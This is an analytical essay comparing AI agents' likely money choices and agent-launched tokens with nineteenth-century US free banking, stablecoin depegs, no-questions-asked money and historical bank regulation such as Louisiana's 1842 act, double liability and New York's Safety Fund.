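Tokens fail much more often than free banks did, much sooner and with much less warning. The gap is so wide that better definitions probably wouldn't close it, although the failure rates aren't strictly comparable. A free bank failed when it broke its promise to noteholders, but a standard agent-launched token comes with no promise, so researchers must choose another sign of failure, such as a loss of holders or a failure to graduate. The failure rate can be less than 1 percent or more than 99 percent, depending on the sign they choose.

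The losses are even harder to compare, because a token has no par value. A one-dollar note that eventually paid 78 cents fell 22 cents short of par, but a token holder's loss depends on the price that holder paid. On February 3, MOLT was 72 percent below its peak. Someone who bought at the peak and sold that day would have lost 72 percent of the investment, while someone who bought early could still have made money.

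Gafarov's accounting shows a deeper difference. If everyone eventually sells a token that has no outside income, then:

*insiders' gain* + *other traders' gain* + *fees* + *money left in the pool* = 0

The pool can pay sellers only with money that buyers put in. If the insiders gain, other traders must lose at least as much, and fees add to the loss. Even if the creator is honest, the buyers of a token with no income can't all get their money back after fees. A free bank, by contrast, could pay all its noteholders in full and still profit from the interest on its assets.

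## Which money do AI agents choose when they can choose?

When researchers ask AI models which money they would use, the models mostly pick Bitcoin for saving and dollar stablecoins for spending. Agents make almost all their blockchain payments in one stablecoin, USDC, largely because developers built the payment systems around it. Currencies issued by agents hardly appear in either the models' answers or the payments.

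### Trading without money

Suppose a baker wants salt, a salt maker wants candles and a candle maker wants bread. No two of them can swap directly, because in each pair only one has what the other wants. But the candle maker can trade candles for salt and then trade the salt for bread. The salt serves as money here, because the candle maker took it only to pass it on.

In *Will money still exist in the agentic economy?*, Krishnan and Imas tested whether agents built on language models could manage without money. Each agent started with one good, wanted another, and could take one action per round. Barter worked when there were very few agents, but with 8 to 12 agents, fewer than half of the trades succeeded. If wants are random among *n* agents, the chance that the agent who has the good you want also wants yours is 1 ÷ (*n* − 1). That is one in seven with 8 agents and one in eleven with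 12.

Adding a central planner helped only slightly. Krishnan and Imas then let the agents give each other IOUs, the closest the experiment came to agents issuing their own currencies. An IOU from a trusted agent could in principle pass from hand to hand as a banknote did. A few more trades went through, but no IOU became money, even though the agents said in conversation that using IOUs as money would be smart.

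Finally, the researchers set up an exchange where agents could post bids and offers in a common money. Every trade succeeded. In a run with eight agents, the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23, and prices never moved.

The exchange gave the agents money, prices and a central place to trade, so it's hard to tell how much the money contributed. If the exchange added no goods, its full success means that some set of swaps could have satisfied everyone. An ordinary computer program could have found those swaps from a list of what each agent had and wanted. The planner's poor results may therefore reflect the limits of those models rather than a need for money. Krishnan and Imas also point out that a real exchange would have frictions that theirs lacked. Because they supplied the money themselves, the experiment didn't test which money agents would pick.

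### Simpler programs that found a money

Much simpler programs had settled on a common medium of exchange decades earlier. *Money as a Medium of Exchange in an Economy with Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Marimon, McGrattan and Sargent, 1990) uses a model by the economists Nobuhiro Kiyotaki and Randall Wright that works much like the salt example. The model has three goods, some of which cost more to store than others. Each agent makes one good and wants another, and agents meet at random.

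Each program had a set of if-then rules, such as "if you hold candles and someone offers salt, accept". When a rule led to the good a program wanted, the program used that rule more often. After many meetings, the good that was cheapest to store generally became the programs' medium of exchange.

These programs started with no knowledge of money, but they got a great deal of practice and were rewarded whenever a rule worked. The language models had learned the theory of money but probably had far less practice, which may be why money emerged among the programs and not among the language models.

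*Agent-based modeling and the sociology of money* (2025) criticizes this kind of simulation for treating money only as a way to avoid the inconvenience of barter and for neglecting the institutions behind it. Such models don't easily account for money that has no use of its own, which matters for agent-launched tokens. The candle maker can safely accept salt because the baker wants to eat it, but nobody has a similar need for a standard Clanker token.

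A later simulation, *Competition of Commodities for the Status of Money in an Agent-based Model* (2014), gave traders many goods that could become money. One good typically served as the general medium of exchange for a long time before another overtook it, and usually only two goods competed for that role.

### What models say they would use

The best-known survey of AI models' monetary choices is the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Which money do AI agents prefer?*, released in March 2026. The institute put 28 open-ended questions, seven for each of four uses of money, to 36 models from six developers. One question asked how an agent should store 100,000 "units of value" for five years. Each model answered every question nine times, for a total of 9,072 answers, which another AI model sorted into categories.

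| | All answers | Saving | Setting prices | Paying | Final settlement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Bitcoin | 48.3% | 79.1% | 47.0% | 36.0% | 30.9% |
| Stablecoins | 33.2% | 6.7% | 29.5% | 53.2% | 43.4% |
| Government currency and bank money | 8.9% | 6.0% | 15.7% | 5.1% | 8.8% |
| Other cryptocurrencies | 4.2% | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3.4% | 9.0% |
| Tokenized assets, such as gold | 1.1% | 4.2% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
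| Units of computing or energy | 0.9% | 0% | 3.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Unclassified | 3.4% | 2.3% | 0.9% | 2.3% | 7.8% |

Bitcoin's overall lead comes from the savings questions. Without them, stablecoins would lead by 42 percent to 38. The institute stresses that about 90 percent of answers favored "digitally-native" money over traditional currency, but that figure counts stablecoins as digitally native, and most stablecoins are promises to pay dollars. If we group stablecoins with government currency and bank money instead, the combined group gets 42 percent of all answers.

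The institute has an interest in the result. It is a nonprofit that studies the policy implications of Bitcoin. Its founder used to run policy for a Bitcoin company, and another of the study's four authors led a US senator's work on Bitcoin. In its press release, the institute said the findings suggested growing demand for Bitcoin payment systems and told policymakers to prepare. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the institute published its prompts, which makes the study much easier to check.

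No prompt mentioned Bitcoin, but some nearly described it. According to the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *Methodology*, the instructions told each model that it was an autonomous agent and should judge money by properties including "censorship resistance" and "counterparty risk", the risk that the other party fails to pay. They also listed volatility, which counts against Bitcoin. But one savings question asked for something "not tied to any single country's monetary policy or banking system", which rules out dollars in a bank.

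*Auditing Asset-Specific Preferences in Financial Large Language Models* (Wu, 2026) tests how the framing of a question affects the way models rank assets. Nine models ranked eight assets, including cash, bank deposits, Treasury bills, gold and Bitcoin. When asked which were most reliable as money, the models gave Bitcoin an average rank of 5.0 and placed it above Treasury bills in only 10 percent of the rankings. When asked to rank the same assets from the standpoint of an autonomous economic agent, they gave Bitcoin an average rank of 1.2 and placed it above Treasury bills every time.

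This strongly suggests that the institute's framing produced much of its result. However, Wu's list had no stablecoins, so Bitcoin and Ethereum were the only money on it that software could easily hold and spend.

Wu also invented a currency called Bitstone with Bitcoin's attributes. The models ranked it about where they ranked Bitcoin, so the name mattered little. An agent that judges currencies from their descriptions might rate an unknown token highly if its creator described it in the right terms. In one open model, Wu found an internal feature linked to Bitcoin. Strengthening the feature raised Bitcoin's average share of the portfolios the model recommended from 8.5 percent to 13.7 percent, and suppressing it cut the share to 3.9 percent.

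The models' choices also varied considerably from one version to the next. The Bitcoin Policy Institute says that smarter models prefer Bitcoin more, based mainly on a rise across several generations of Anthropic's Claude. But *Models*, the institute's page of detailed results, shows Bitcoin's share falling from 88.5 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 52 percent with Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the highest intelligence score in the study, chose stablecoins 57 percent of the time. These answers are a risky basis for predicting what newer models would say, let alone what they would do with real money. The institute acknowledges that models' stated preferences don't predict adoption.

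### Did any model propose a currency issued by agents?

The institute reports that models "invented their own currency" 86 times, proposing units of energy or computing such as kilowatt-hours or hours of processor time. All 86 answers were to questions about setting prices rather than saving or paying.

A unit can be used to quote prices without being a currency. For example, a contract can set a price of 100 kilowatt-hours and let the customer pay the equivalent in dollars, with no new token or issuer. ClawCoin is based on a similar idea but adds a promise of redemption.

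The institute doesn't report any answer that proposed a currency issued by an agent, but its categories would have hidden one. The AI judge would probably have filed it under other cryptocurrencies, computing units or unclassified. Those three categories contain 773 answers, or 8.5 percent of the total. The share that proposed an agent-issued currency must be far lower, because the three categories also include choices such as Ethereum and cases where a model refused to answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 alone accounts for 93 of the 304 unclassified answers, often because it broke character or wouldn't engage with the question.

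The questions were also about which money models would use, and none of the published examples covered whether models would issue their own. A model might launch a token to raise funds and still refuse another agent's token as payment.

### What agents pay with

In *Who Pays the Agent?*, a report for the trading firm Keyrock, Harvey counts 176 million payments through Coinbase's x402 system. They were worth $73 million in total, and 98.6 percent of them were in USDC. Keyrock wrote the report with Coinbase and two other companies that have a stake in agents' payments.

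Agents use stablecoins here rather than cards because the payments are small. About three-quarters of the payments were below 30 cents, which is roughly the fixed fee on a card transaction. An agent buying a 3-cent weather forecast by card would pay about ten times the price of the forecast in fees.

But many of these payments weren't ordinary purchases. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, made on the Base blockchain between September 2025 and June 2026. In 21 percent of them, a wallet paid itself or money circulated within a closed group of wallets. Another 64 percent were between wallets that appeared to be linked, usually because the same source had funded them.

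In one case, someone put 10,000 USDC into a group of 337 wallets, which made 31.6 million payments to a single hub. The hub took in about $416,000 and sent 98 percent of it back to the original funder, so the same money must have gone around many times. This was cheap because the companies that process x402 payments cover the blockchain fees. Ling and colleagues estimate that anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million payments for about $356,000 in fees, or about a quarter of a cent each.

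A company that manages wallets for its customers' agents may fund them all from one account, so linked wallets don't prove deception. Ling and colleagues therefore give only a range for genuine trade. At most $20.3 million of the payments could be genuine, and only $188,000 demonstrably went from apparently independent payers to services in Coinbase's public catalog. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* reports $15 million on all blockchains up to April 2026, which is within that range. This figure excludes the test payments and fake trades that Visa's research partner could identify.

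*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counted another 11.6 million payments on Base in the 30 days to early August, worth $639,000 in total, or an average of 5.5 cents each. It describes this as an active market but doesn't separate independent customers from linked wallets. Even if every payment came from an independent customer, the total was only about $21,000 a day, compared with about $158,000 a day in Ling and colleagues' data. Some of the drop may be because the two studies covered different payment processors.

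The data are also weak evidence of which currency agents would choose for themselves. A seller using x402 lists the assets it will accept, and USDC is the default. An agent buying a weather forecast has to pay in a currency the seller accepts, even if it would choose Bitcoin in a survey. Ling et al. and Jin et al. both identified payments by looking for USDC transfers, so their studies couldn't have found payments in an agent's own token. Harvey's 98.6 percent is the only one of these figures that compares currencies.

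When agents shop for people, they mostly use the money those people already have. Visa expects cards to remain a good fit for purchases such as flights and subscriptions. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026) reports that Mastercard wants shopping agents to pay with a "tokenized" card, which is a secure stand-in for the customer's own card and not a new currency.

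In China, Alipay's service for payments through AI agents handled more than 120 million transactions in one week of February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Alipay’s AI Payment and Health Apps Top 100 Million Users*. That is nearly as many as Ling and colleagues found on Base in nine months. The week was far from typical, though. FashionUnited's *Alipay introduces artificial intelligence payment infrastructure* puts the service's total at 300 million by late May, so the average after that week was at most about 12 million a week. Even so, AI-assisted shopping may well be paid for mainly with ordinary money from existing accounts.

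### Many currencies or a few?

If every agent issued its own currency and nobody agreed on a common one, the agents would be trading in something close to the barter market that Krishnan and Imas tested. Each would start with something only it could make and would have to find a seller who wanted it. With 100 such currencies, the agents would have 4,950 pairs to price, but a common money would reduce that to 100 prices.

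Software can reduce this problem by converting currencies automatically. An agent could accept FROG tokens, sell them into a trading pool and buy USDC with the proceeds within seconds, for a small fee. But the agent would need a common money to convert into, and it would have little reason to hold FROG between trades. So many tokens could exist while only a few served as money.

The evidence therefore points to a few established monies, though it is much better evidence of what developers have built than of what agents prefer. Developers could also change the defaults quickly. A newer payment system from Stripe and the blockchain company Tempo handles cards, stablecoins and Bitcoin's Lightning network, although it processed only about $25,000 in its first few weeks.

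Nearly all banknotes of the free banking era promised payment in dollars, so a shopkeeper could accept notes from a dozen banks and still set all his prices in dollars. If AI agents come to use money from many issuers, those issuers seem much more likely to offer competing promises to pay dollars than thousands of separate currencies with floating prices.

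## Does money work if every payment requires a judgement about the issuer?

If AI agents come to use many issuers' promises to pay dollars, somebody has to judge whether each promise is good. Money works badly when the two parties to every payment have to do this themselves, and much better when a few specialists do it or when the backing is so safe that there is little to judge. Software can make checking an issuer take almost no effort, but it can't find what the issuer hides, and it may make runs faster.

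### No questions asked

Gary Gorton's research found that brokers priced banknotes accurately, but he thinks the notes were poor money. A discount could be a fair estimate of cost and risk, but someone still had to look it up, and both sides had to agree on it. Gorton (2013), in *The Development of Opacity in U.S. Banking*, quotes the historian William Graham Sumner's description of a merchant who studied a worn note for two or three minutes and held it up to the light to look for pinholes. Banks filed notes on slender pins, so a note with many holes had often been in a bank and was probably genuine. At three minutes a note, a merchant who took in 40 notes a day would have spent two hours examining them.

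Gorton and the legal scholar Jeffery Zhang describe "constant haggling and arguing over the value of notes" in a passage that Gerald Dwyer quotes in the Bitcoin Policy Institute's *What Does U.S. Free Banking Tell Us About Stablecoins?* (2025). They think good money should be "information-insensitive", meaning that its price doesn't move when news arrives. Their *May a Thousand Stablecoins Bloom* (2025) gives the example that the price of apples should change after a drought, but a ten-dollar bill should always pass for ten dollars. Money that meets this standard is no-questions-asked money, which people accept at par without checking who issued it.

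The old complaints don't show how common the haggling was. D. R. Whitney, another writer Gorton quotes, describes a merchant who sorted notes into two piles, one for the city's solvent banks and one for all the others, and needed a note reporter only for the second. This is fairly close to George Selgin's view that merchants took the notes their own bank would take and didn't think much about them.

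### How knowing more can make money worse

Money might work better when people know less about its issuer, even though more information usually helps a market. Problems arise when one side of a payment knows more than the other.

Suppose one note in every hundred will pay only 50 cents on the dollar, and nobody can tell which. The average one-dollar note is worth 99.5 cents, and people can pass all of them at the same price. Now suppose the people paying with notes learn which ones are bad, but shopkeepers still can't tell. Someone who holds a hundred notes and spends ten this week will include the bad one. One in ten of the notes on offer is then bad, and their average value falls to 95 cents. A shopkeeper who understands this will give no more than 95 cents for any of them. People with good notes would rather keep or redeem them, so the share of bad notes rises further. Chicago's private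 bankers did much the same in 1861, keeping the better notes and paying out the worse ones.

Gorton therefore defines no-questions-asked money as money that nobody has an incentive to investigate privately, with everyone aware of this. In a simple version of the idea, checking pays only if:

*amount* × *chance the issuer is bad* × *share lost if it is* > *cost of checking*

For a $10 payment with a 1 percent chance of losing half its value, the expected loss is 5 cents. If a check takes 10 cents' worth of the shopkeeper's time, nobody checks and the notes pass freely. If a rumor raises the chance of loss to 20 percent, the expected loss becomes $1 and everybody starts checking at once. Gorton calls a financial crisis an "information event" for this reason.

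As checks replaced notes, American banks moved toward money that people could accept without judging each issuer. Checks on local banks passed at full value, though people at first refused checks from out of town. The first American clearinghouse opened in New York in 1853 so that banks could exchange checks in one place. Clearinghouses also examined their members and made them publish weekly balance sheets, but kept the examiners' findings secret. In a panic, they withheld even more information about individual banks and issued IOUs backed by all the members, so depositors only had to judge whether the banks as a group could pay.

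Gorton argues that banks also kept their share prices from revealing their condition. They made single shares so expensive that few people could trade them, and after 1872 actively traded bank stocks disappear from a large sample of New York share prices. The timing fits, but this part of the argument is less secure because rich families and business associates held many of these shares and may have kept them for reasons unrelated to preventing runs.

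The drawback of secrecy is the risk of runs. If a deposit is always worth exactly one dollar, bad news can't lower its price a little. People can only keep the deposit or get rid of it, and in a run they all try to get rid of it.

### What happened when uniform notes arrived

*Real effects of supplying safe private money* (Xu and Yang, 2024) provides the best measurement of what safe money was worth to the economy. It studies national banks, which Congress created during the Civil War. These banks were privately owned and run, but federal bonds fully backed their notes, and every national bank had to accept the others' notes at face value. Two towns that each had a national bank could therefore trade using these notes without any discount.

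Banks choose where to open, so towns with national banks might have grown faster even without them. To address this, Xu and Yang used the law's capital requirements, which depended on town population. A national bank needed $50,000 in capital in a town with fewer than 6,000 people, and $100,000 in a town with between 6,000 and 50,000. They selected 147 towns with fewer than 6,000 people in 1870, no national bank by 1875, and between 4,000 and 8,000 people in 1880. Suppose two of these towns start with 4,000 people, and one grows to 5,000 and the other to 7,000. Either could probably support a bank, but founders in the second would have to raise twice as much capital.

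For each town, Xu and Yang calculated how easily it could trade with everywhere else:

*access* = sum over all other places of *population* ÷ (*monetary cost* × *transport cost*⁴)

The monetary cost is 1, its minimum, when both places have a national bank. Otherwise it rises with the distance people must travel to get a currency both sides will use. A new bank in one town can therefore help neighboring towns. For example, access rose sharply in New Mexico although no new national bank opened there.

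Staying below 6,000 people raised a town's access by about 62 percent. Raising access by one standard deviation, a sizable difference between towns, increased the value of farm and factory output per adult man by 15.1 percent between 1880 and 1890.

National banks also made loans, which could have caused the growth, so in a second test Xu and Yang ignored the town's own bank and used only changes elsewhere in the network. The effect dropped to 6.2 percent, or 6.8 percent when they also ignored new banks within 25 miles. These lower figures are probably safer, since a distant bank was less likely to be lending in the town. Factories bought more materials but added little machinery, which also suggests that long-term credit wasn't responsible. But national banks specialized in short-term loans, the kind a factory needs to buy materials, and Xu and Yang say they can't fully rule out an effect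 of credit.

A bigger difficulty in applying the result to free banking is that, as Gorton notes, a federal tax essentially forced the old state banknotes out of existence after the Civil War. A town without a national bank in 1875 was therefore probably using coin, checks, government "greenbacks" or national banknotes from somewhere else, rather than wildcats' notes. So Xu and Yang provide good evidence that towns gained from being close to a network that supplied and redeemed uniform money. They didn't measure what the country gained by getting rid of the free banks' notes, which could have been more or less than what these towns gained.

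### Was private money the problem, or American law?

Selgin thinks Gorton blames private money for faults in American law. In the Cato Institute's *Making Money Myths*, he responds to a paper in which Gorton and two co-authors measure a currency's "distance" from the no-questions-asked ideal. A distance of zero means everyone accepts the currency at par. They write that they know of no widely used private money that reached zero without government backing.

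Selgin replies that most American notes did meet that standard near home. They fell short farther away because the law kept banks from opening branches and there were too few clearinghouses to return the notes. A bank with a branch in every large city can redeem its notes wherever they turn up. Selgin cites White's finding that branches helped to keep Scottish notes at par. One author wrote in 1811 that the whole kingdom preferred banknotes to gold guineas.

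Scotland is small, so Canada is a harder test. Economists who studied it for the Bank of Canada found that notes regularly traded at a discount away from home until an 1890 law required every bank to arrange redemption in seven cities, from Halifax to Victoria. Selgin answers that the discounts had already become slight, and that the bankers themselves had proposed the arrangement in a December 1888 circular. Within a year of the circular, and before the law passed, most banks had agreed to redeem one another's notes. If his dates are right, the law mostly confirmed what the banks were already doing.

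Bordo (2025) takes a position between the two camps, concluding that American free banks failed the no-questions-asked test and that Canada's chartered banks and the American national banks passed it. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) is more critical of Scotland, describing "a history of instability" before modern rules required banks to back their notes pound for pound. That description fits the suspensions of 1772 and 1797 better than it fits noteholders' losses, which were small.

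Scotland and Canada are strong evidence that private issuers can supply money that passes at par, but they don't show that money can work without judgments about issuers. In Scotland, bankers made those judgments on the public's behalf. In the United States, the private clearinghouses that Gorton himself describes did a similar job.

Dwyer doubts that the old discounts tell us much about stablecoins. A free bank had one office, travel to it was expensive, and news about the bank was slow. People can redeem a stablecoin from anywhere almost instantly, depending on their contract with the issuer. When he wrote in September 2025, USDT was trading at $0.9998 and USDC at $0.9999.

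Nic Carter makes a similar case in *The Last Word on Stablecoins and Free Banking* and adds that traders have a strong incentive to find a weak issuer and bet against it. But instant redemption removes only the expense and delay of a trip to the issuer, which could still fail.

Selgin goes further and calls the history a "red herring", because nobody is proposing stablecoins as the national currency and they only supplement the dollars people already have. This is a good answer for a shopper who can pay by card instead, but a weaker one for an AI agent on a payment system where nearly every seller expects USDC.

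### Stablecoins that fell below a dollar

In March 2023 USDC fell to 88 cents. Its issuer, Circle, had disclosed that about $3.3 billion of its roughly $40 billion in reserves was at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed, and deposit insurance covered almost none of it. Even if Circle had lost the entire deposit, its other reserves would have been worth about 92 cents per coin, more than people got by selling at 88 cents. But it was a weekend, so holders couldn't redeem their coins until the banks reopened, and they couldn't be sure Circle had no other problems.

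This episode gives both sides some support. As Gorton and Zhang would expect, one piece of news made people question a coin they had been accepting at par. The 12 percent discount was also far larger than the half percent or so on a sound New York bank's notes in Philadelphia, so Dwyer goes too far when he says that stablecoin prices bear no relationship to the variation in the free banking era. But the price recovered within days, so people who waited lost nothing, and funds that bought at 88 cents made almost 14 percent.

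The recovery isn't good evidence that a private currency can regain its value without government help, though, because it followed the government's decision to protect all of the failed bank's depositors. Carter argues that the GENIUS Act prevents a repeat by barring regulated issuers from holding large uninsured deposits. That would deal with the cause of this particular fall.

Discounts still occurred after the law passed. USD1, another dollar stablecoin, temporarily fell to 94 cents, according to PYMNTS's *USD1’s Slide to 94 Cents Shows What Stablecoins Can Cost Corporate Treasurers* (November 30, 2026). A company that had to sell $10 million of USD1 at that price to pay its staff would have been $600,000 short. The price alone isn't enough to tell whether holders doubted the reserves or too many of them wanted to sell at once, but the company's loss is the same either way.

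A stablecoin can also stay at par while people lose access to money connected with it, so checking only its price can miss the problem. In November 2026 USDS, the stablecoin of the Sky project, held its price while withdrawals from a linked pool, stUSDS, remained frozen. Iqbal (2026), in *USDS peg holds as Sky stUSDS withdrawals stall*, traces the trouble to Sky co-founder Rune Christensen's admission of a $77 million debt. Iqbal thinks the pool's depositors bear the risk, rather than USDS holders.

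The worst failures have involved coins without proper reserves. TerraUSD relied on a sister token, Luna, to hold its price at a dollar. Luna lost 99 percent of its value in one week of 2022 (Harrison 2022, *Cryptocurrency Crashes Recall the Wild Days of "Free Banking"*). Dwyer says that such a coin depends on people believing its price will return to a dollar, and that sooner or later they will stop believing it. Gorton, Selgin, Dwyer and Carter could probably all agree that such a coin is bad money.

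### What if software can check the issuer?

If an AI agent could look up a stablecoin's price, reserve reports and redemption record in a tenth of a second for a hundredth of a cent, Sumner's merchant would no longer lose two hours a day. When the coin trades at 98.5 cents, the agent can ask for 10.15 coins instead of 10 and immediately sell them for dollars. Two agents that rely on the same published price have nothing to haggle over. This answers the part of Gorton and Zhang's objection that concerns time and trouble.

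An agent that has to wait for payment still bears some risk. An agent that agrees today to do a month's work for 100 coins loses money if the coin falls before payday. It can avoid this by pricing the work in dollars, but then the customer bears the loss. The risk is much larger with a standard agent-launched token, because there is no promise of redemption to pull its price back to par. Software can instantly read the token's current price from its trading pool but can't look up next week's price.

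Cheaper analysis also gives more holders a reason to investigate the issuer. A company that holds $1 million in a stablecoin with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a tenth of its value has an expected loss of $10. It wouldn't pay an analyst $500 to investigate, but it would pay a cent for software to do it, and might run the software every minute. If Gorton is right that people's lack of interest in the issuer helps to keep money at par, cheap software could make par harder to maintain.

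This needn't matter if every agent learns the same thing at the same time, since nobody can then pass bad coins to someone who knows less. The greater danger is that some agents have better data than others. A blockchain records how many coins an issuer has created, but not what is in its bank account. Carter says that issuers under the GENIUS Act must publish their reserves monthly, so an agent may be relying on figures that are several weeks old. The agent also sees only what the issuer chose to report or what an auditor could confirm. Michigan's bank commissioners had the same problem with the silver-topped boxes of nails.

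Easy checking should therefore help issuers with simple, short-term reserves, because anyone who looks closely will find nothing alarming, and hurt issuers whose assets are hard to value. This is an inference from the theory, and nobody has yet tested it on a large population of AI agents.

### Runs at machine speed

Gorton and Zhang suggest several possible triggers for a run on stablecoins, such as accounting errors at a few issuers, a belief that issuers are creating unbacked coins, or the collapse of a crypto exchange. None of these requires AI, but AI agents could react to them faster than people do. Gorton and Zhang would prefer a government digital currency.

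Mukherjee (2026) predicts in *AI agents are coming for your bank's easy money* that AI tools will move idle dollars "in milliseconds" to wherever they earn slightly more. The column is about bank deposits, and it is a forecast rather than evidence. Still, an agent that can move money for a better interest rate can also move it because of a rumor.

Fast redemptions can cause trouble even for an issuer with enough assets. Suppose an issuer has $10 billion of coins outstanding, backed by $1 billion in cash and $9 billion in Treasury bills, and can sell $2 billion of the bills an hour. If holders redeem $5 billion over a working day, it pays all of them on time. If their agents request the same $5 billion within a minute, it can pay the first $1 billion immediately, but the other $4 billion takes two hours. Other agents may see the queue and join it. On a Saturday, the wait could last until Monday.

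Fast software could also stop a run. An agent that trusts the reserves might start buying at 99 cents, before the price falls to 88. Which effect would be stronger depends on how many agents have spare dollars when others are selling, and on whether they trust the issuer. In March 2023, buyers seeking a discount didn't stop USDC from falling 12 percent.

The similarity of the agents also matters. Suppose 1,000 agents each hold $1 million of a stablecoin, and each has a 1 percent chance per day of wrongly deciding that the issuer is in trouble. If they err independently, about ten of them sell on a typical day, and the issuer easily pays out $10 million. If they all run the same model on the same data, the average amount of selling is the same, but on most days none of them sell, and about once every hundred days they all sell and the issuer has to find $1 billion.

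The evidence on how alike real agents would be is only indirect. In Wu's experiment on how models rank assets, nine models all placed Bitcoin above Treasury bills once the question described the models as autonomous agents. This suggests that different models can share a preference when they get the same prompt. But two successive versions of Claude gave quite different answers in the survey of models' monetary choices, and ranking assets in a survey is very different from selling them in a panic.

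One remedy from eighteenth-century Scotland might suit AI agents well. A clause in the Bank of Scotland's notes let the bank delay payment for six months if it added interest. An AI agent could calculate at once whether the interest was fair compensation for waiting, and an agent with no bills due might prefer to wait. But Carter says the GENIUS Act requires issuers to redeem at par on the same day, so an issuer under that law couldn't include such a clause.

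## What oversight emerged in the nineteenth century, and what did it achieve?

Besides requiring banks to deposit bonds, states tried to make private notes safe by inspecting banks, telling them what assets to hold, making shareholders cover some of the losses, and insuring noteholders. Inspection alone achieved little. The state schemes that did best gave power over a bank to people who would lose money if it failed. Congress eventually made notes safe nationwide by having the federal government guarantee them, but banks then had little reason to issue more notes when people most needed them.

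### Inspectors and published accounts

In 1829 New York appointed three commissioners to inspect the banks in its new insurance scheme, which was unusual for a state at the time. They had to visit each bank three times a year. With about 90 banks, that came to about 270 visits a year, or 90 for each commissioner if they traveled separately.

The commissioners could ask a court to close a bank that was insolvent or had broken the law, but not one that was merely lending recklessly. They also couldn't own bank shares, which kept them impartial. But *An Antebellum Lesson* (Clement, 2010), an article about Weber's research, points out that this left them with no money at stake. Their careers and reputations were still at stake.

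Inspectors also relied on the banks' own reports. The FDIC (2024), which insures American bank deposits, compares the rules in six states. New York's insured banks at first reported their condition once a year, so a weak bank had to look sound on only one day each year. Indiana's insured banks reported every month.

In 1843 New York stopped routine bank visits. Banks sent quarterly reports instead, and officials examined a bank only if they believed it was insolvent or had filed a false report. This was cheaper, but a dishonest banker was unlikely to report evidence of his own fraud. A commissioner had found Michigan's boxes of nails only because he visited the bank.

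### Louisiana's rules on coin and short loans

Louisiana regulated what its banks held as well as what they reported. Edmund Forstall, a New Orleans bank president and state legislator, disliked how heavily southern banks lent on mortgages. He thought a bank should keep coin equal to a third of everything it owed on demand. A version of this idea became law after the governor vetoed an earlier bill (Vasconcellos 2021, *Edmund J. Forstall and the Louisiana Banking Act of 1842*).

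The act treated a bank's capital separately from the money it owed to noteholders and depositors. The bank had to back its notes and deposits with one-third coin and two-thirds loans due within 90 days. It could fund longer loans, which the act called "dead weight", only from capital. A bank short of coin couldn't add to its dead weight.

A bank with $300,000 of notes and deposits and $150,000 of capital would need $100,000 in coin and $200,000 in short loans, and it could put the other $150,000 into mortgages. If a run began, it could stop making new loans and collect about $2,200 a day as its short loans came due. By comparison, Dwyer's imaginary free bank had ten cents in coin for each dollar of notes.

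Louisiana's banks also had to settle with each other in coin every week, and they couldn't pay dividends while they weren't redeeming notes. A three-member Board of Currency, whose salaries the banks paid, enforced the rules. It collected a statement from each bank every Saturday, published the last one of each month, and examined each bank at least quarterly.

A lawsuit soon limited the information the board could demand. In October 1842 the board told the Union Bank to prepare lists of its debtors, its real estate and its loans to stockholders. The bank refused but offered to open its books. Witnesses estimated that the lists would cost between $300 and $1,000, and one thought the work would take two months. Judge Simon ruled in *State v. Union Bank of Louisiana* (1843) that the bank owed the board only the weekly statement, and that board members could read the books themselves. The ruling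 spared the banks the expense of further reports, but learning anything beyond the weekly totals now depended on the board's diligence in examining the books.

The act was painful at first. Credit became scarcer, and the stronger banks resumed coin payments early and avoided converting the weaker banks' notes. As a result, Vasconcellos writes, 35 percent of noteholders couldn't convert their notes in 1842.

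In October 1857, a panic spread from New York to New Orleans and seriously tested the rules. According to newspaper reports collected in *7558. Bank of New Orleans (New Orleans, LA)*, the city's four chartered banks and two of its free banks kept paying coin. Three other free banks stopped within hours.

This is decent evidence that the act helped, but the chartered banks had refused to take the free banks' notes that morning, which must have encouraged the run. Vasconcellos also partly credits cotton exports. The act probably made the chartered banks stronger, and they then used some of that strength to protect themselves in ways that hurt their competitors.

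### Double liability

Shareholders with double liability could lose what they had invested in a failed bank and then have to pay as much again. Suppose shareholders put in $50,000, and the bank fails owing $100,000 with assets worth $70,000. The receiver, the official who winds up the bank, can call on the shareholders for the missing $30,000. If the owners of half the shares have no money left, the receiver can collect only $25,000, and creditors get 95 cents on the dollar instead of the 70 they would get without double liability.

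Massachusetts adopted extended liability for bank shareholders in 1811. New York tried it in 1827, dropped it two years later and brought it back in 1850. Congress applied it to national banks in 1863, and by 1930 all but four states applied it to the banks they chartered. According to research cited in Goodspeed (2017), *Liability Insurance, Extended Liability, Branching, and Financial Stability*, the early states chose it as a cheaper alternative to setting up a supervisory agency.

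The cost fell on shareholders, including many who had no part in running the bank. When banks failed in large numbers during the Great Depression, the rule bankrupted some of these people, and most states repealed it.

The effect of double liability is hard to measure because states that adopted it may have differed from the others in other ways. Goodspeed therefore compared banks in neighboring counties on opposite sides of a state line, where farms, trade and customers were probably similar. The sample covers 972 banks in 202 counties between 1794 and 1863.

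Each extra year under double liability was associated with a 0.1 percentage point lower chance of bank failure, and a full percentage point lower during the panic of 1857. Banks that had been under the rule for longer also borrowed less relative to their capital and kept larger reserves. But having the rule in a given year made little difference, except in the panic of 1837. Goodspeed attributes this to owners taking time to change how they ran their banks. That seems reasonable, since the rule works mainly by making people more careful.

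### New York's Safety Fund

The idea of insuring banknotes came to New York from China. Merchants in Canton who held charters to trade with foreigners were liable for each other's debts, and Joshua Forman, a businessman from Syracuse, proposed making banks liable in the same way. Forman argued that because the banks shared the right to issue the state's paper money, they should share responsibility for it.

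The Safety Fund that New York set up in 1829 was a weaker version of this. Each bank paid in half a percent of its capital every year until it had contributed 3 percent. A bank with $100,000 of capital paid $500 a year for six years, whether it lent carefully or recklessly. One legislator warned at the time that the fund would make the public less watchful.

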